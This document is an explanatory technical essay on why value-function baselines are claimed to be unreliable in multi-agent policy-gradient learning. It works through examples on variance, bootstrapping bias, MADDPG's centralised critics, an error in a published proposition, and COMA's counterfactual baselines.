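# Why value-function baselines are unreliable in multi-agent policy gradients

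## Policy gradients, baselines and agents that learn at the same time

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. One family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, stores the agent's behaviour as adjustable probabilities, lets the agent act, and shifts probability towards the actions that preceded high reward. Each shift is noisy because it is based on a limited number of samples, so practical versions nearly always reduce the noise by first subtracting a reference level, the baseline, from the reward. The standard baseline is a value function, a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from the present situation.

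Learning a value baseline is routine for a single agent. When several agents learn at once, each agent's future reward also depends on what the others do, and their behaviour changes throughout training. For that reason, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) called value baselines "problematic" in multi-agent settings in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Whether they are right depends on which properties of a baseline require accurate predictions, and most of that can be seen with one agent.

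### The estimator and its noise

At each step t the agent is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and depends on parameters θ, which in a modern agent are the weights of a neural network. The return G_t is the sum of rewards from step t onward, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

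```
G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + ...
```

Training should raise the expected return, J. The obstacle is that the agent has no formula for its surroundings and so cannot differentiate the reward. It can differentiate its own probabilities, and that turns out to be enough. For a single decision with reward r(a):

```
∇J = Σ_a r(a) ∇π(a) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) ∇π(a)/π(a) = E[ r(a) ∇log π(a) ]
```

The last expression is an average over the actions the agent takes, so we can estimate it from sampled play. The factor ∇log π(a) is the score, the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more likely. With many steps, the same formula holds with the return in place of the reward. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, applies this formula directly. It plays an episode to the end, then for each step moves the parameters by a small multiple α of the return times the score.

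```
θ ← θ + α G_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)
```

The policy gradient estimate points in the right direction on average, but any single sample may not. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) names high variance as the main limitation of policy gradient methods. The return after one action also contains the effects of every earlier and later action, so the noise tends to grow with the length of the episode.

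### Subtracting a baseline

Let b(s) be any number that depends on the state but not on the action the agent then takes. Replace G_t by G_t − b(s_t) in the update. The extra term has this expected value:

```
E[ b(s) ∇log π(a|s) ] = b(s) Σ_a π(a|s) ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s)
                      = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s)
                      = b(s) ∇1 = 0
```

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the baseline b does not change the expected gradient. The argument does not require b to be a good prediction, so b can be a constant or the output of a neural network with random weights. Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 2001, give the argument in this form for a constant b and credit Williams with the earlier proof. A baseline can also reduce variance by removing the part of the return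 that the state already predicts, but a poor baseline may not reduce it at all (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026).

The effect can be large. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action with reward 10 and an action with reward 11. It takes the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single softmax logit. At θ = 0, this probability is one half, and the score is +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one. The true gradient is 0.25, because the better action's reward is one unit higher and its probability rises by 0.25 per unit of θ.

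| Reward received | Score | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline 10.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | +0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.25 |

Both columns average 0.25, the true gradient. In the third column, the two possible samples are 5.5 and −5. Their standard deviation is 5.25, or 21 times the gradient, so the agent would have to average about 440 plays to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. With the baseline, every sample equals the gradient and the variance is zero.

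Both rewards are positive, so without a baseline each update makes whichever action the agent took more likely, even if it was the worse one. With a value baseline, as Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, an action gains probability only if its reward exceeds the current average. For problems with one decision and fixed rewards, they prove that, given an exact value baseline, every update after some point raises the probability of the best action. Without a baseline, if any worse action also has a positive reward, updates in the wrong direction never stop. Both versions eventually reach the best action, but they take different paths, and with a finite training budget the path determines how good the agent is when training stops.

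### Why the value function, and what would be better

The baseline of 10.5 was the average reward under the current policy. The general form of this baseline is the value function V(s), the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. With V as the baseline, return minus baseline is a noisy estimate of the advantage, so the update raises the probability of better-than-average actions and lowers the probability of the others. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, say this choice yields almost the lowest possible variance.

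The "almost" has a precise meaning. Since b does not move the mean of the estimate, minimising the variance amounts to minimising the expected squared size of the estimate, E[‖∇log π‖² (G − b)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

```
b_opt(s) = E[ ‖∇log π(a|s)‖² G | s ] / E[ ‖∇log π(a|s)‖² | s ]
```

The optimal baseline, b_opt, is an average of returns in which each action is weighted by its squared score. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) prove the general result in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, and show that any other baseline adds variance equal to the expected squared score times the squared distance from b_opt. Weaver and Tao had proved the narrower result that the best *constant* baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches one. In their three-state test problem, the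 best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward for γ = 0.4 and very near the average for γ = 0.99.

Dayan found in 1990 that with two actions, the optimal baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action. Suppose the agent in the example has improved and now chooses the action with reward 11 with probability 0.9. The value function is then 10.9, and the optimal baseline is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11 = 10.1. The variance is again zero with the optimal baseline, compared with 0.0576 with the value function and about 9.18 with no baseline. The value function is suboptimal here but still removes more than 99 per cent of the variance. When the two actions are equally likely, the two baselines are equal, which is why 10.5 did so well.

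Practitioners still use V mainly because it takes less computation. The optimal baseline weights each sample by the squared length of its score, and *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) explains that computing this is demanding for a large network. Dropping the weights leaves an ordinary regression problem, predicting the return from the state, whose solution is V. Some recent work on language models has returned to the weighted form. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives it again for whole generated responses, with weights given by the squared norm of the response's total score.

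Lower variance does not guarantee faster learning. In a small decision problem, Liu and colleagues found that the exact minimum-variance baseline could approach the best action more slowly and less steadily than the plain value function. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) study natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the update by the probability of the sampled action. Without a baseline, this variant can settle permanently on a worse action. With the value baseline, it converges to the best policy, although the variance of its estimates is unbounded in both cases. They conclude that the baseline helps by making individual updates less aggressive. The argument about many agents relies largely on variance, which can be calculated exactly in small examples but is only a proxy for learning speed.

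### A critic can do two different jobs

Any learned value function used in training is called a critic, and the policy it helps to train is called the actor. Critics are used in two ways, and an error in the critic has very different consequences in each.

A critic V can serve as the baseline. The agent keeps acting, sums the rewards it receives from step t onward, and subtracts V(s_t). By the three-line proof, errors in V can make the gradient estimate noisier but do not bias it.

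A critic can also replace part of the return. In bootstrapping, the agent takes one reward and adds the critic's estimate for the next state, r_t + γV(s_{t+1}). This reduces the noise, because chance events later in the episode no longer affect the estimate. But the next state depends on the action, so the proof for baselines no longer applies and the critic's errors enter the expected gradient. Suppose the agent with the even choice now reaches a further state after each action, and the reward of 10 or 11 arrives one step later. The critic correctly values the worse state at 10 but values the better one at 9.5 instead of 11. The bootstrapped estimates are then 9.5 × 0.5 = 4.75 and 10 × (−0.5) = −5, and their average is −0.125. The agent learns to prefer the worse action, and more samples only make this outcome more certain. Subtracting an equally inaccurate baseline would have left the average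 at 0.25. Schulman and colleagues call bias more pernicious than variance because even unlimited data does not remove it.

Their generalised advantage estimation (GAE) lets one parameter set how far to lean on the critic. It starts from the one-step error of the critic's prediction,

```
δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)
```

and adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

```
GAE_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + ...
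```

The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 only δ_t remains, a one-step bootstrapped estimate that has low variance but is biased unless V is exact. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel and leave the discounted return minus V(s_t). The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add no bias. Values in between average the one-step, two-step and longer estimates, with each weight λ times the previous one. In a long episode, the estimate relies heavily on the critic even when λ is close to 1. With λ = 0.95 and 200 steps to go, the full return has a weight of 0.95^199, about 0.00004.

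When a paper describes its method, "value baseline" often means a critic used both as a baseline and for bootstrapping, and an objection to one use may not apply to the other. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a state-value baseline fitted to complete returns is unbiased, while bootstrapping reduces variance but introduces bias.

### How good learned baselines are in practice

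In practice, critics are neural networks, and some predict returns poorly. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined agents that learn to move simulated bodies with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), two standard algorithms that restrict how much the policy can change in one update. On a two-legged walking task, the value network fitted its training target closely, but its predictions were off by about 50 per cent when measured against the policy's actual returns. The training target came partly from the network's previous predictions, so a close fit to it did not guarantee accurate predictions of the returns.

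They then estimated the same gradient repeatedly with different baselines and compared the spread. A near-exact value function, fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy, gave much less variance than the learned network. The learned network gave less variance than no baseline, but the reduction looked small at the roughly 2,000 samples that implementations normally use. Even so, agents trained without a baseline ended with almost an order of magnitude less reward. Each agent trained alone, with no teammates whose learning could shift the critic's target. Critics are therefore normally inaccurate even with one agent. Showing that many agents make critics inaccurate does not yet show that the baseline has stopped helping.

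In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) attribute much of the inaccuracy in value estimates to too little training of the value network. When they gave the network more update steps per round, the plain policy gradient matched or beat PPO on the standard simulated-control benchmarks. They also suggest that PPO's limit on policy change helps because it gives the value network time to catch up with the policy, and a similar argument comes up with many agents. How much a baseline helps depends on the task. In *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), removing PPO's baseline raised variance most in long continuous-control tasks, while in CartPole, a short pole-balancing task, methods without a critic often did better than standard PPO.

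The widest comparison so far, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 1,200 training runs. It compares PPO with a critic to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which instead samples several attempts from the same starting point and uses their average reward as the baseline. More samples per update reduce variance but not bias, so the critic should help most when samples are few, and it did. On short mathematics problems with a language model, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO from about 1,000 attempts per update, but only matched the versions that bootstrapped less. On a simulated running task with 200 steps, the lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO still led at 65,536 attempts per update, the largest batch tested.

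### Several agents and one reward

When several agents act, the next state and the rewards depend on all of their actions. The formal model is a Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each of the N agents, and transition probabilities T(s'|s, a_1, ..., a_N). Each agent i may receive only a private observation o_i of the state. Agents' rewards can differ and even conflict, but much of the dispute over baselines concerns the fully cooperative case, in which all agents receive the same reward.

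Each agent can then run REINFORCE separately. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) describes how agent i multiplies the common return by the score of its own action and uses the result to update its own parameters. The common return doesn't show how much agent i contributed to it, and working that out is the credit-assignment problem. For agent i, the effects of its teammates' choices are noise that obscures the effects of its own.

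In a minimal example, three agents play a game where each chooses 0 or 1 once, without seeing the others' choices. All three receive a reward of 1 if they all choose 1, and 0 otherwise. Each agent initially chooses 1 with probability 0.5, so the expected reward is 1/8.

Look at the game from the side of agent 1. If it chooses 1, its reward is 1 whenever both teammates also choose 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Now let the teammates learn until each chooses 1 with probability 0.8. The same choice by agent 1 pays off 64 per cent of the time, although agent 1 has done nothing differently and the rules are as before. This is non-stationarity: what one agent's actions lead to changes because the other agents' policies change. In a game with states the same thing happens to the transitions, since agent i experiences an average over its teammates' policies,

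```
P(s'|s, a_i) = Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i|s) T(s'|s, a_i, a_-i)
```

where a_-i stands for the actions of everyone except i. When π_-i changes, so does the left-hand side. A critic fitted before the teammates improved would still predict 1/8 where the value for the same agent 1 is now 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. Such a critic is stale, and whether its error harms the gradient or only adds noise depends on which of its two jobs it does.

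Critics differ in the information they are given. A decentralised critic takes as input only one agent's observations and actions. It suits independent learning, where each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. This breaks the algorithm's assumptions, though Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that it often achieves good results anyway. A centralised critic takes as input the global state or all agents' observations, and sometimes all their actions too. It is used only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations, an arrangement known as centralised training with decentralised execution. Lowe and colleagues gave their centralised critic every agent's action because the transition probabilities T no longer shift once all the actions are given. The long-run value of a joint action can still drift, since it depends on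 what the other agents do later.

The three-line proof carries over to the multi-agent case. Agent i's baseline must not depend on agent i's own current action, but it may depend on the teammates' actions, provided the agents draw their actions independently given the state. With a_-i held fixed, agent i's probabilities still sum to one, so the gradient of that sum is still zero. Castellini and colleagues prove this for a baseline that includes the teammates' actions. The three-agent game has one step and no states, so a decentralised value baseline and a centralised one that takes in only the state are the same single number for the whole game.

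That number is V = 1/8, and we can calculate its effect on agent 1 exactly. Let the parameter be the probability that agent 1 chooses 1, as in a two-action example that Lowe and colleagues use. At 0.5, the score is +2 for choosing 1 and −2 for choosing 0. (If the parameter were a logit, as in the choice between 10 and 11, every variance below would be sixteen times smaller and the comparison would be the same.) The true gradient is the probability that both teammates choose 1, which is 0.25.

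| What happens | Probability | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline 1/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three choose 1 | 1/8 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1, at least one teammate chooses 0 | 3/8 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both columns of estimates average 0.25, as they must. Without a baseline, the mean square is 4 × 1/8 = 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.0625, leaves a variance of 0.4375. With the baseline, the mean square is 0.4375 and the variance is 0.375.

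The exact value function therefore removes only one seventh of the noise, whereas it removed all of it in the choice between 10 and 11. The second row shows part of the problem. Agent 1 made the right choice, but a teammate did not, so the update pushes agent 1 away from the right choice. A better critic would not help, because 1/8 is already the exact value. 1/8 is also the best constant baseline, because the squared score is 4 for either action and weighting by it leaves the average unchanged. All of this holds with the teammates' policies fixed at 0.5, without any non-stationarity.

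## The case that other agents' learning undermines value baselines

In the three-agent game, an exact value baseline removes only a seventh of the noise even when nobody's policy changes. Lowe and colleagues further object that the other agents are learning too, so a baseline that is exact now will soon be wrong. They make this objection in a single sentence, calling value baselines "problematic in multi-agent settings due to the non-stationarity issues mentioned previously". They give only the conclusion there, but an argument for it can be assembled from the rest of their paper and later work.

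### Why the target moves

A value function predicts the return under all the agents' current policies, and agent i controls only one of them. Agent i's expected return can therefore change when the other agents update their policies, even if its own policy stays the same, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) state formally in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*.

A lone agent's critic also goes out of date, but only because the agent's own policy updates change the returns the critic should predict. With several agents, as Lowe and colleagues stress, the agent's own policy no longer explains the change. A decentralised critic receives the same observation as before, followed by different returns, and nothing in its input distinguishes the two cases. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same confusion for single actions, where an agent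 cannot tell whether a changed reward comes from its own action or from another agent's exploration.

The effect grows with the number of agents. In the three-agent game, the value is the product of the three probabilities of choosing 1. If all three rise from 0.5 to 0.8, the value rises about fourfold, from 0.125 to 0.512. With ten agents and the same rule, the same change in each probability raises the value from about 0.001 to 0.107, a factor of 110. For any one agent, nine of the ten probability changes behind that increase are made by other agents.

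A critic lags behind such a target. Suppose it closes a tenth of the gap to the true value at each update, while the true value rises by 0.01 between updates. The critic eventually trails by 0.09 after each update, which is most of the game's starting value of 0.125. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) proves a bound on this kind of error for agents that learn over a network. Besides the usual sampling terms, the bound depends on the ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's.

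For a lone agent the delay usually shrinks as the policy settles, but competing agents may never settle. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first responds to that, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Lowe and colleagues saw something similar in a covert communication task, where one agent sends another a message while a third tries to read it. The rewards oscillated as the two sides adapted to each other, and decentralised methods often failed to get past this. Separate rewards don't remove the problem because, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out, the others' actions still affect which state comes next.

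A stale critic does the most harm when it is also used for bootstrapping, because its errors then bias the expected gradient. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* adds that bootstrapping with several agents relies on a sample of the other agents' actions, which represents their full policies poorly.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning algorithms into five groups by how they handle changes in other agents' behavior: ignore, forget, respond to target models, learn models, and theory of mind. An ordinary value baseline belongs at the unsophisticated end because it takes no account of the other agents and adapts only as new returns gradually outweigh old ones.

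This makes it plausible that value baselines work less well when many agents learn, but it doesn't establish how much worse they get or whether an agent would be better off without one. Lowe and colleagues offer no proof on either point, and none of their experiments compares the same algorithm with and without a value baseline. Their closest formal support is Proposition 1, which comes directly before the sentence about baselines.

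### Proposition 1 and the missing baseline

The proposition concerns N agents that each choose 0 or 1 once. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θ_i, which starts at 0.5 for every agent. The agents estimate the gradient from a single sample. If the estimate's inner product with the true gradient is positive, a small step along the estimate raises the expected reward. According to the proposition, the probability that the inner product is positive is proportional to 0.5^N, so it halves with each added agent.

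As printed, the proposition is wrong. Its reward is 1 whenever all the agents choose the same action, whether that action is 0 or 1. The expected reward and its gradient are then

```
J = θ_1 θ_2 ··· θ_N + (1−θ_1)(1−θ_2) ··· (1−θ_N)

∂J/∂θ_i = Π_{j≠i} θ_j − Π_{j≠i} (1−θ_j)
```

At θ = 0.5 the two products are equal, so the gradient is zero. With two teammates, for example, agent 1 matches both of them a quarter of the time whether it chooses 0 or 1, so it has no reason to prefer either action. Every estimate therefore has an inner product of zero with the true gradient, and the probability of a positive inner product is 0 for any number of agents.

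The proof in the appendix starts from the same reward but switches partway through to a reward of 1 only if all the agents choose 1, as in the three-agent game. With this reward, the second product disappears, each component of the true gradient is 0.5^(N−1), and the claim holds. Without a baseline, the estimate is the reward times the score, so it is zero unless every agent chooses 1. That happens with probability 0.5^N, and every component is then positive. The appendix also drops a factor of 2 from the score, which halves the estimate but does not change its sign.

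So the repaired proposition is true, and for three agents the chance is 1/8. But in the other 7/8 of plays the estimate is exactly zero, so the agents' policies don't change, and no sample points the wrong way.

The calculation so far has no baseline. Subtracting the exact value, 1/8, from the reward as a baseline gives the estimates below. The true gradient has three equal components, so its inner product with the estimate has the same sign as the sum of the estimate's components.

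| Agents choosing 1 | Probability | Sum of components, no baseline | Sum of components, baseline 1/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 1/8 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Two | 3/8 | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 3/8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| None | 1/8 | 0 | 0.75 |

Both columns average 0.75, which is three times the true gradient of 0.25. With the baseline, the estimate points the right way in the first, third and fourth rows, which raises the chance of a correct direction from 1/8 to 5/8. When a play fails, the baseline makes each agent's choice less likely, and this helps whenever most of the agents chose 0. The baseline also introduces a 3/8 chance of a small step in the wrong direction.

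For any odd number of agents, the chance with the baseline is 1/2 + 0.5^N, so it approaches one half instead of zero. The baseline doesn't need to be accurate, because any number strictly between 0 and 1 leaves the signs in the table unchanged. With three agents, a badly stale critic that predicts 0.6 also gives 5/8. By the proposition's own measure, value baselines help a great deal, and stale ones help as much as exact ones.

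That measure makes value baselines look better than they are because it ignores the size of the steps. A fairer measure is the number of plays the agents must average before the standard error of one agent's gradient estimate falls to the size of its gradient. In this game, N agents need 2^N − 1 plays without a baseline and 2^N − 2 with the exact value as the baseline, so the baseline saves one play for any N. Three agents need seven plays without it and six with it, and ten agents need 1,023 and 1,022.

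This weakness of value baselines in teams is real, but it arises because success is rare and depends on every agent, not because of non-stationarity. According to the appendix, the variance of the gradient falls as agents join, although the paper's abstract describes a variance that increases with their number. The signal-to-noise ratio gets worse in the example because the gradient shrinks faster than its standard deviation.

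### A critic that takes in every action

Lowe and colleagues propose multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), an algorithm that gives each agent i its own critic during training. The critic, Q_i(x, a_1, ..., a_N), takes in all the agents' actions and information x about the state, which in the simplest case consists of every agent's observations. Separate critics let the agents have different or opposed rewards.

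The premise is that the transition probabilities stay fixed once all the actions are given. This matters a lot for MADDPG because it learns from a replay buffer, a store of past plays generated by older policies. Suppose the buffer in the three-agent game holds a record that agent 1 chose 1 and received 0. After the teammates have improved, that record makes choosing 1 look worse than it is. A record of all three agents' actions, 1, 1 and 0, with a reward of 0 remains correct whatever they learn later.

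For each batch of stored plays, the algorithm fits the critic to the target

```
y = r_i + γ Q_i'(x', a_1', ..., a_N')
```

where Q_i' is a slowly updated copy of the critic and the next actions a' come from slowly updated copies of all the policies. The target depends on those next actions, which is why the value of a joint action can still drift.

MADDPG's policies are deterministic, so each maps an observation to a single action. The algorithm computes how Q_i would change if agent i's action changed slightly while the others' actions stayed fixed, then moves agent i's policy in the direction that raises Q_i. This update contains no sampled return and no score, so there is nothing to subtract a baseline from. MADDPG therefore replaces the return with a critic rather than repairing the value baseline, and errors in a critic used this way bias the gradient, unlike errors in a baseline.

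The paper's explanation of why this reduces variance also needs a qualification. Lowe and colleagues say that the critic removes a source of uncertainty because it takes the other agents' actions as inputs. In the three-agent game, an exact critic outputs 1 if all three agents choose 1, and 0 otherwise, which is the reward they receive. Multiplying it by the score gives the same estimates as before, 2 or 0, with the same variance of 0.4375. The variance falls only if the algorithm compares the critic's outputs for different actions of agent i while holding the teammates' actions fixed. MADDPG does this through the slope of the critic, and the counterfactual baseline does so by averaging.

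### The cooperative communication test

Lowe and colleagues trained six algorithms for 25,000 episodes, with ten random seeds, on a task with two agents and three coloured landmarks. One agent, the speaker, observes the colour of the target landmark and can send messages. The other, the listener, can move and observes where the landmarks are, but not which one is the target. Both receive a reward based on the listener's distance from the target.

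DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends, has a critic that takes in only one agent's observation and action. DQN learns action values and picks the action with the highest value. The other three alternatives are policy-gradient methods with probabilistic policies.

| Algorithm | Average distance from the target | Episodes in which the listener reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
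| MADDPG | 0.133 | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 0.456 | 32.0% |
| DQN | 0.754 | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 1.573 | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 2.071 | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 3.333 | 13.6% |

The gap between the first two rows is good evidence that a critic benefits from the other agent's observations and actions, since that is the main difference between the two algorithms. It isn't evidence about baselines, because neither algorithm uses one. The lower rows are also inconclusive about baselines, because TRPO and actor-critic differ from MADDPG in their policies and their use of past data as well as in their critics, and TRPO also had a different batch size. REINFORCE, which the paper describes as using the sampled return, came last. If anything, this slightly favours learned value functions, but the comparison is too loose to be strong evidence.

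The paper tentatively attributes the failures mainly to an inconsistent gradient signal rather than to changing policies. If the speaker sends the right message and the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker is penalized. This credit-assignment problem would arise even with a listener that never learned. The paper also reports that traditional policy-gradient methods could learn a version in which the listener only had to reconstruct the speaker's observation in a single step. Both agents' policies change during training in that version too, so it is hard to blame the changes alone for the failures.

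MADDPG's advantage over DDPG was much smaller in a navigation task where agents must spread out to cover several landmarks. With three agents, MADDPG had 0.209 collisions per episode and DDPG had 0.375. With six agents, the figures were 1.366 and 1.585, and the average distances from the landmarks were almost identical, at 3.345 and 3.350. A problem that grows with the number of agents should have produced a wider gap, although these results come from one task and three seeds.

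### How the claim spread

Later surveys mostly repeated the paper's conclusions without these qualifications. The 2018 survey of deep multi-agent learning by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describes the exponential fall in the chance of a correct step as "formally shown", and says that MADDPG reduces variance by removing non-stationarity, which conflates two different problems. An applied paper, *Risk-Aware Energy Scheduling for Edge Computing with Microgrid* (2020), repeats the proof and its mistake. It rewards agents when all their actions are equal, but gives the expected reward as 0.5^N, which is correct only if a single joint action is rewarded.

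Later papers state the stationarity premise more strongly than the original result. Lowe and colleagues showed that the transitions are stationary given all agents' actions. Papoudakis and colleagues wrote that each MADDPG agent perceives the environment as stationary. *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms* (2025) says that global information makes "the learning problem" stationary, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that centralised training resolves non-stationarity. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* is more careful, stating that such training *tends to reduce* the problem and noting that agents learning independently have performed well in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of combat tasks from a strategy game.

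Some recent work separates the two sources of trouble. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the randomness in the other agents' sampled actions from the non-stationarity that arises when everyone updates at once. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), which builds on the analysis in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021), gives an approximate formula for the first source:

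```
Var(gradient estimate of agent i) ≈ σ²_self + (N − 1) σ²_others
```

The first term comes from agent i's own exploration and the second from the sampled actions of the other N − 1 agents. If each agent adds a similar amount of noise, the variance grows in proportion to N, and the agents need proportionally more data to keep the error constant. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient* confirms this growth in a controlled congestion game. In the three-agent game, σ²_others instead shrinks as N grows, because the reward becomes rarer with each added agent. In both cases the noise would remain if every policy were frozen, and even an up-to-date baseline cannot track it if it takes in only the state.

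## The case for counterfactual baselines

Lowe and colleagues objected that a value baseline goes out of date. In the same year, *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) raised an objection that applies even when the baseline is exact and current. When a team shares a reward, the return minus V(s) compares the whole team's performance with its average, which leaves the credit-assignment problem unsolved.

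They start from the simplest way to train a cooperative team with a centralised critic. Each agent i follows the gradient estimate

```
∇log π_i(a_i|τ_i) · ( r + γ V(s') − V(s) )
```

where τ_i is the agent's own history of observations and actions and s' is the next state. The scores differ between agents, but the number in brackets is the same for all of them. That is why, in the three-agent game, a wrong choice by agent 3 makes agents 1 and 2 less likely to repeat the right one. Teammates that still explore, trying actions partly at random, cause such accidents constantly, and a larger team has more of them.

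Foerster and colleagues address this problem with COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), an algorithm that gives each agent its own baseline. The baseline estimates the team's expected return if that agent resampled its action from its policy while its teammates kept the same actions.

### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

The idea comes from Wolpert and Tumer, who asked in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001) how to reward each agent in a large group of learning programs so that the group does well. If every agent's reward is the group's total score, the rewards are aligned, because whatever raises an agent's reward also raises the total. But each agent then has trouble detecting its own effect among everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer call this problem opacity, and measure it by how much an agent's reward responds to the others' moves relative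 to its own. They compare it to stock options, which motivate employees better in a small company than in a large one, where an employee can hardly see any effect on the share price.

Subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own move lowers the opacity and keeps the alignment. A difference reward does this by replacing the agent's action with a fixed default action c_i:

```
D_i = r(s, a) − r(s, (a_-i, c_i))
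```

The second term is the reward the team would have received if agent i had taken the default action and the other agents had acted as they did. Agent i cannot influence it, so any action that raises D_i raises the team's reward by the same amount.

To calculate the second term, the designer needs either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to the same state and replay the step. Foerster and colleagues point out that, with a simulator, each agent needs its own extra simulation, and that StarCraft, the strategy game they tested on, does not allow such replays.

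Difference rewards also require a default action, and a bad choice can make the method useless. In the three-agent game, if agent 1's default is 0, the second term is always 0 because the team earns nothing when agent 1 chooses 0. The difference reward then equals the ordinary reward. If the default is 1, agent 1 receives −1 when it chooses 0 and both teammates choose 1, and 0 otherwise. Its gradient estimate is then 2 in one eighth of plays and 0 in the rest, which is the same distribution as with no baseline, so the variance is 0.4375 with either default.

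Wolpert and Tumer found that the default mattered in larger groups too. In their test, each player chose which of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night was worth most when a moderate number of people came. When players went out once a week, the best default was attending a seventh of every night. This move is impossible, but it stands in for the player's average behaviour, and the group rapidly reached the optimum with it. Staying at home as the default gave quite good results, and attending every night gave poor ones. Giving every player the group's total reward worked adequately for small groups but increasingly badly as the number of players grew.

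The success of the average move suggests subtracting the average itself. Wolpert and Tumer call the result the aristocrat utility:

```
AU_i = r(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b|s) r(s, (a_-i, b))
```

The sum runs over every action b that agent i could have taken, each weighted by its probability under the agent's current policy, so there is no need to choose a default action. But the agent's reward now depends on its own policy, so the reward changes as the agent learns from it. Wolpert and Tumer call this the self-consistency problem, and for practical use they preferred a fixed default.

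The three-agent game shows the circularity. Suppose both teammates choose 1. If agent 1 chooses 1 with probability 0.5, its aristocrat utility is +0.5 for choosing 1 and −0.5 for choosing 0. Once it has learned to choose 1 with probability 0.9, these utilities become +0.1 and −0.9. An algorithm that stores an estimated utility for each action, such as Q-learning, therefore changes its own targets as it learns. However, the difference between the two utilities is 1 in both cases, and the expected policy gradient depends on the utilities only through that difference.

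### The counterfactual advantage

COMA takes advantage of this. It trains a centralised critic Q(s, a) to estimate the expected return when the team takes joint action a in state s, and then computes for each agent

```
A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b|τ_i) Q(s, (a_-i, b))
```

The second term is the counterfactual baseline. The formula is the aristocrat utility with Q in place of the immediate reward, so it also includes the later consequences of an action. The critic estimates the values of the actions that agent i did not take, so the team needs no extra simulations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as difference rewards computed from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

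The baseline depends on the teammates' actions and on agent i's policy, but not on the action agent i sampled. With the state, histories and teammates' actions held fixed, the baseline is constant and agent i's action probabilities still sum to one, so it adds no bias, by the three-line proof. The proof requires the agents to choose independently. If a teammate could see agent i's action before choosing, a_-i would carry information about a_i, and agent i's action probabilities given a_-i would no longer equal π_i.

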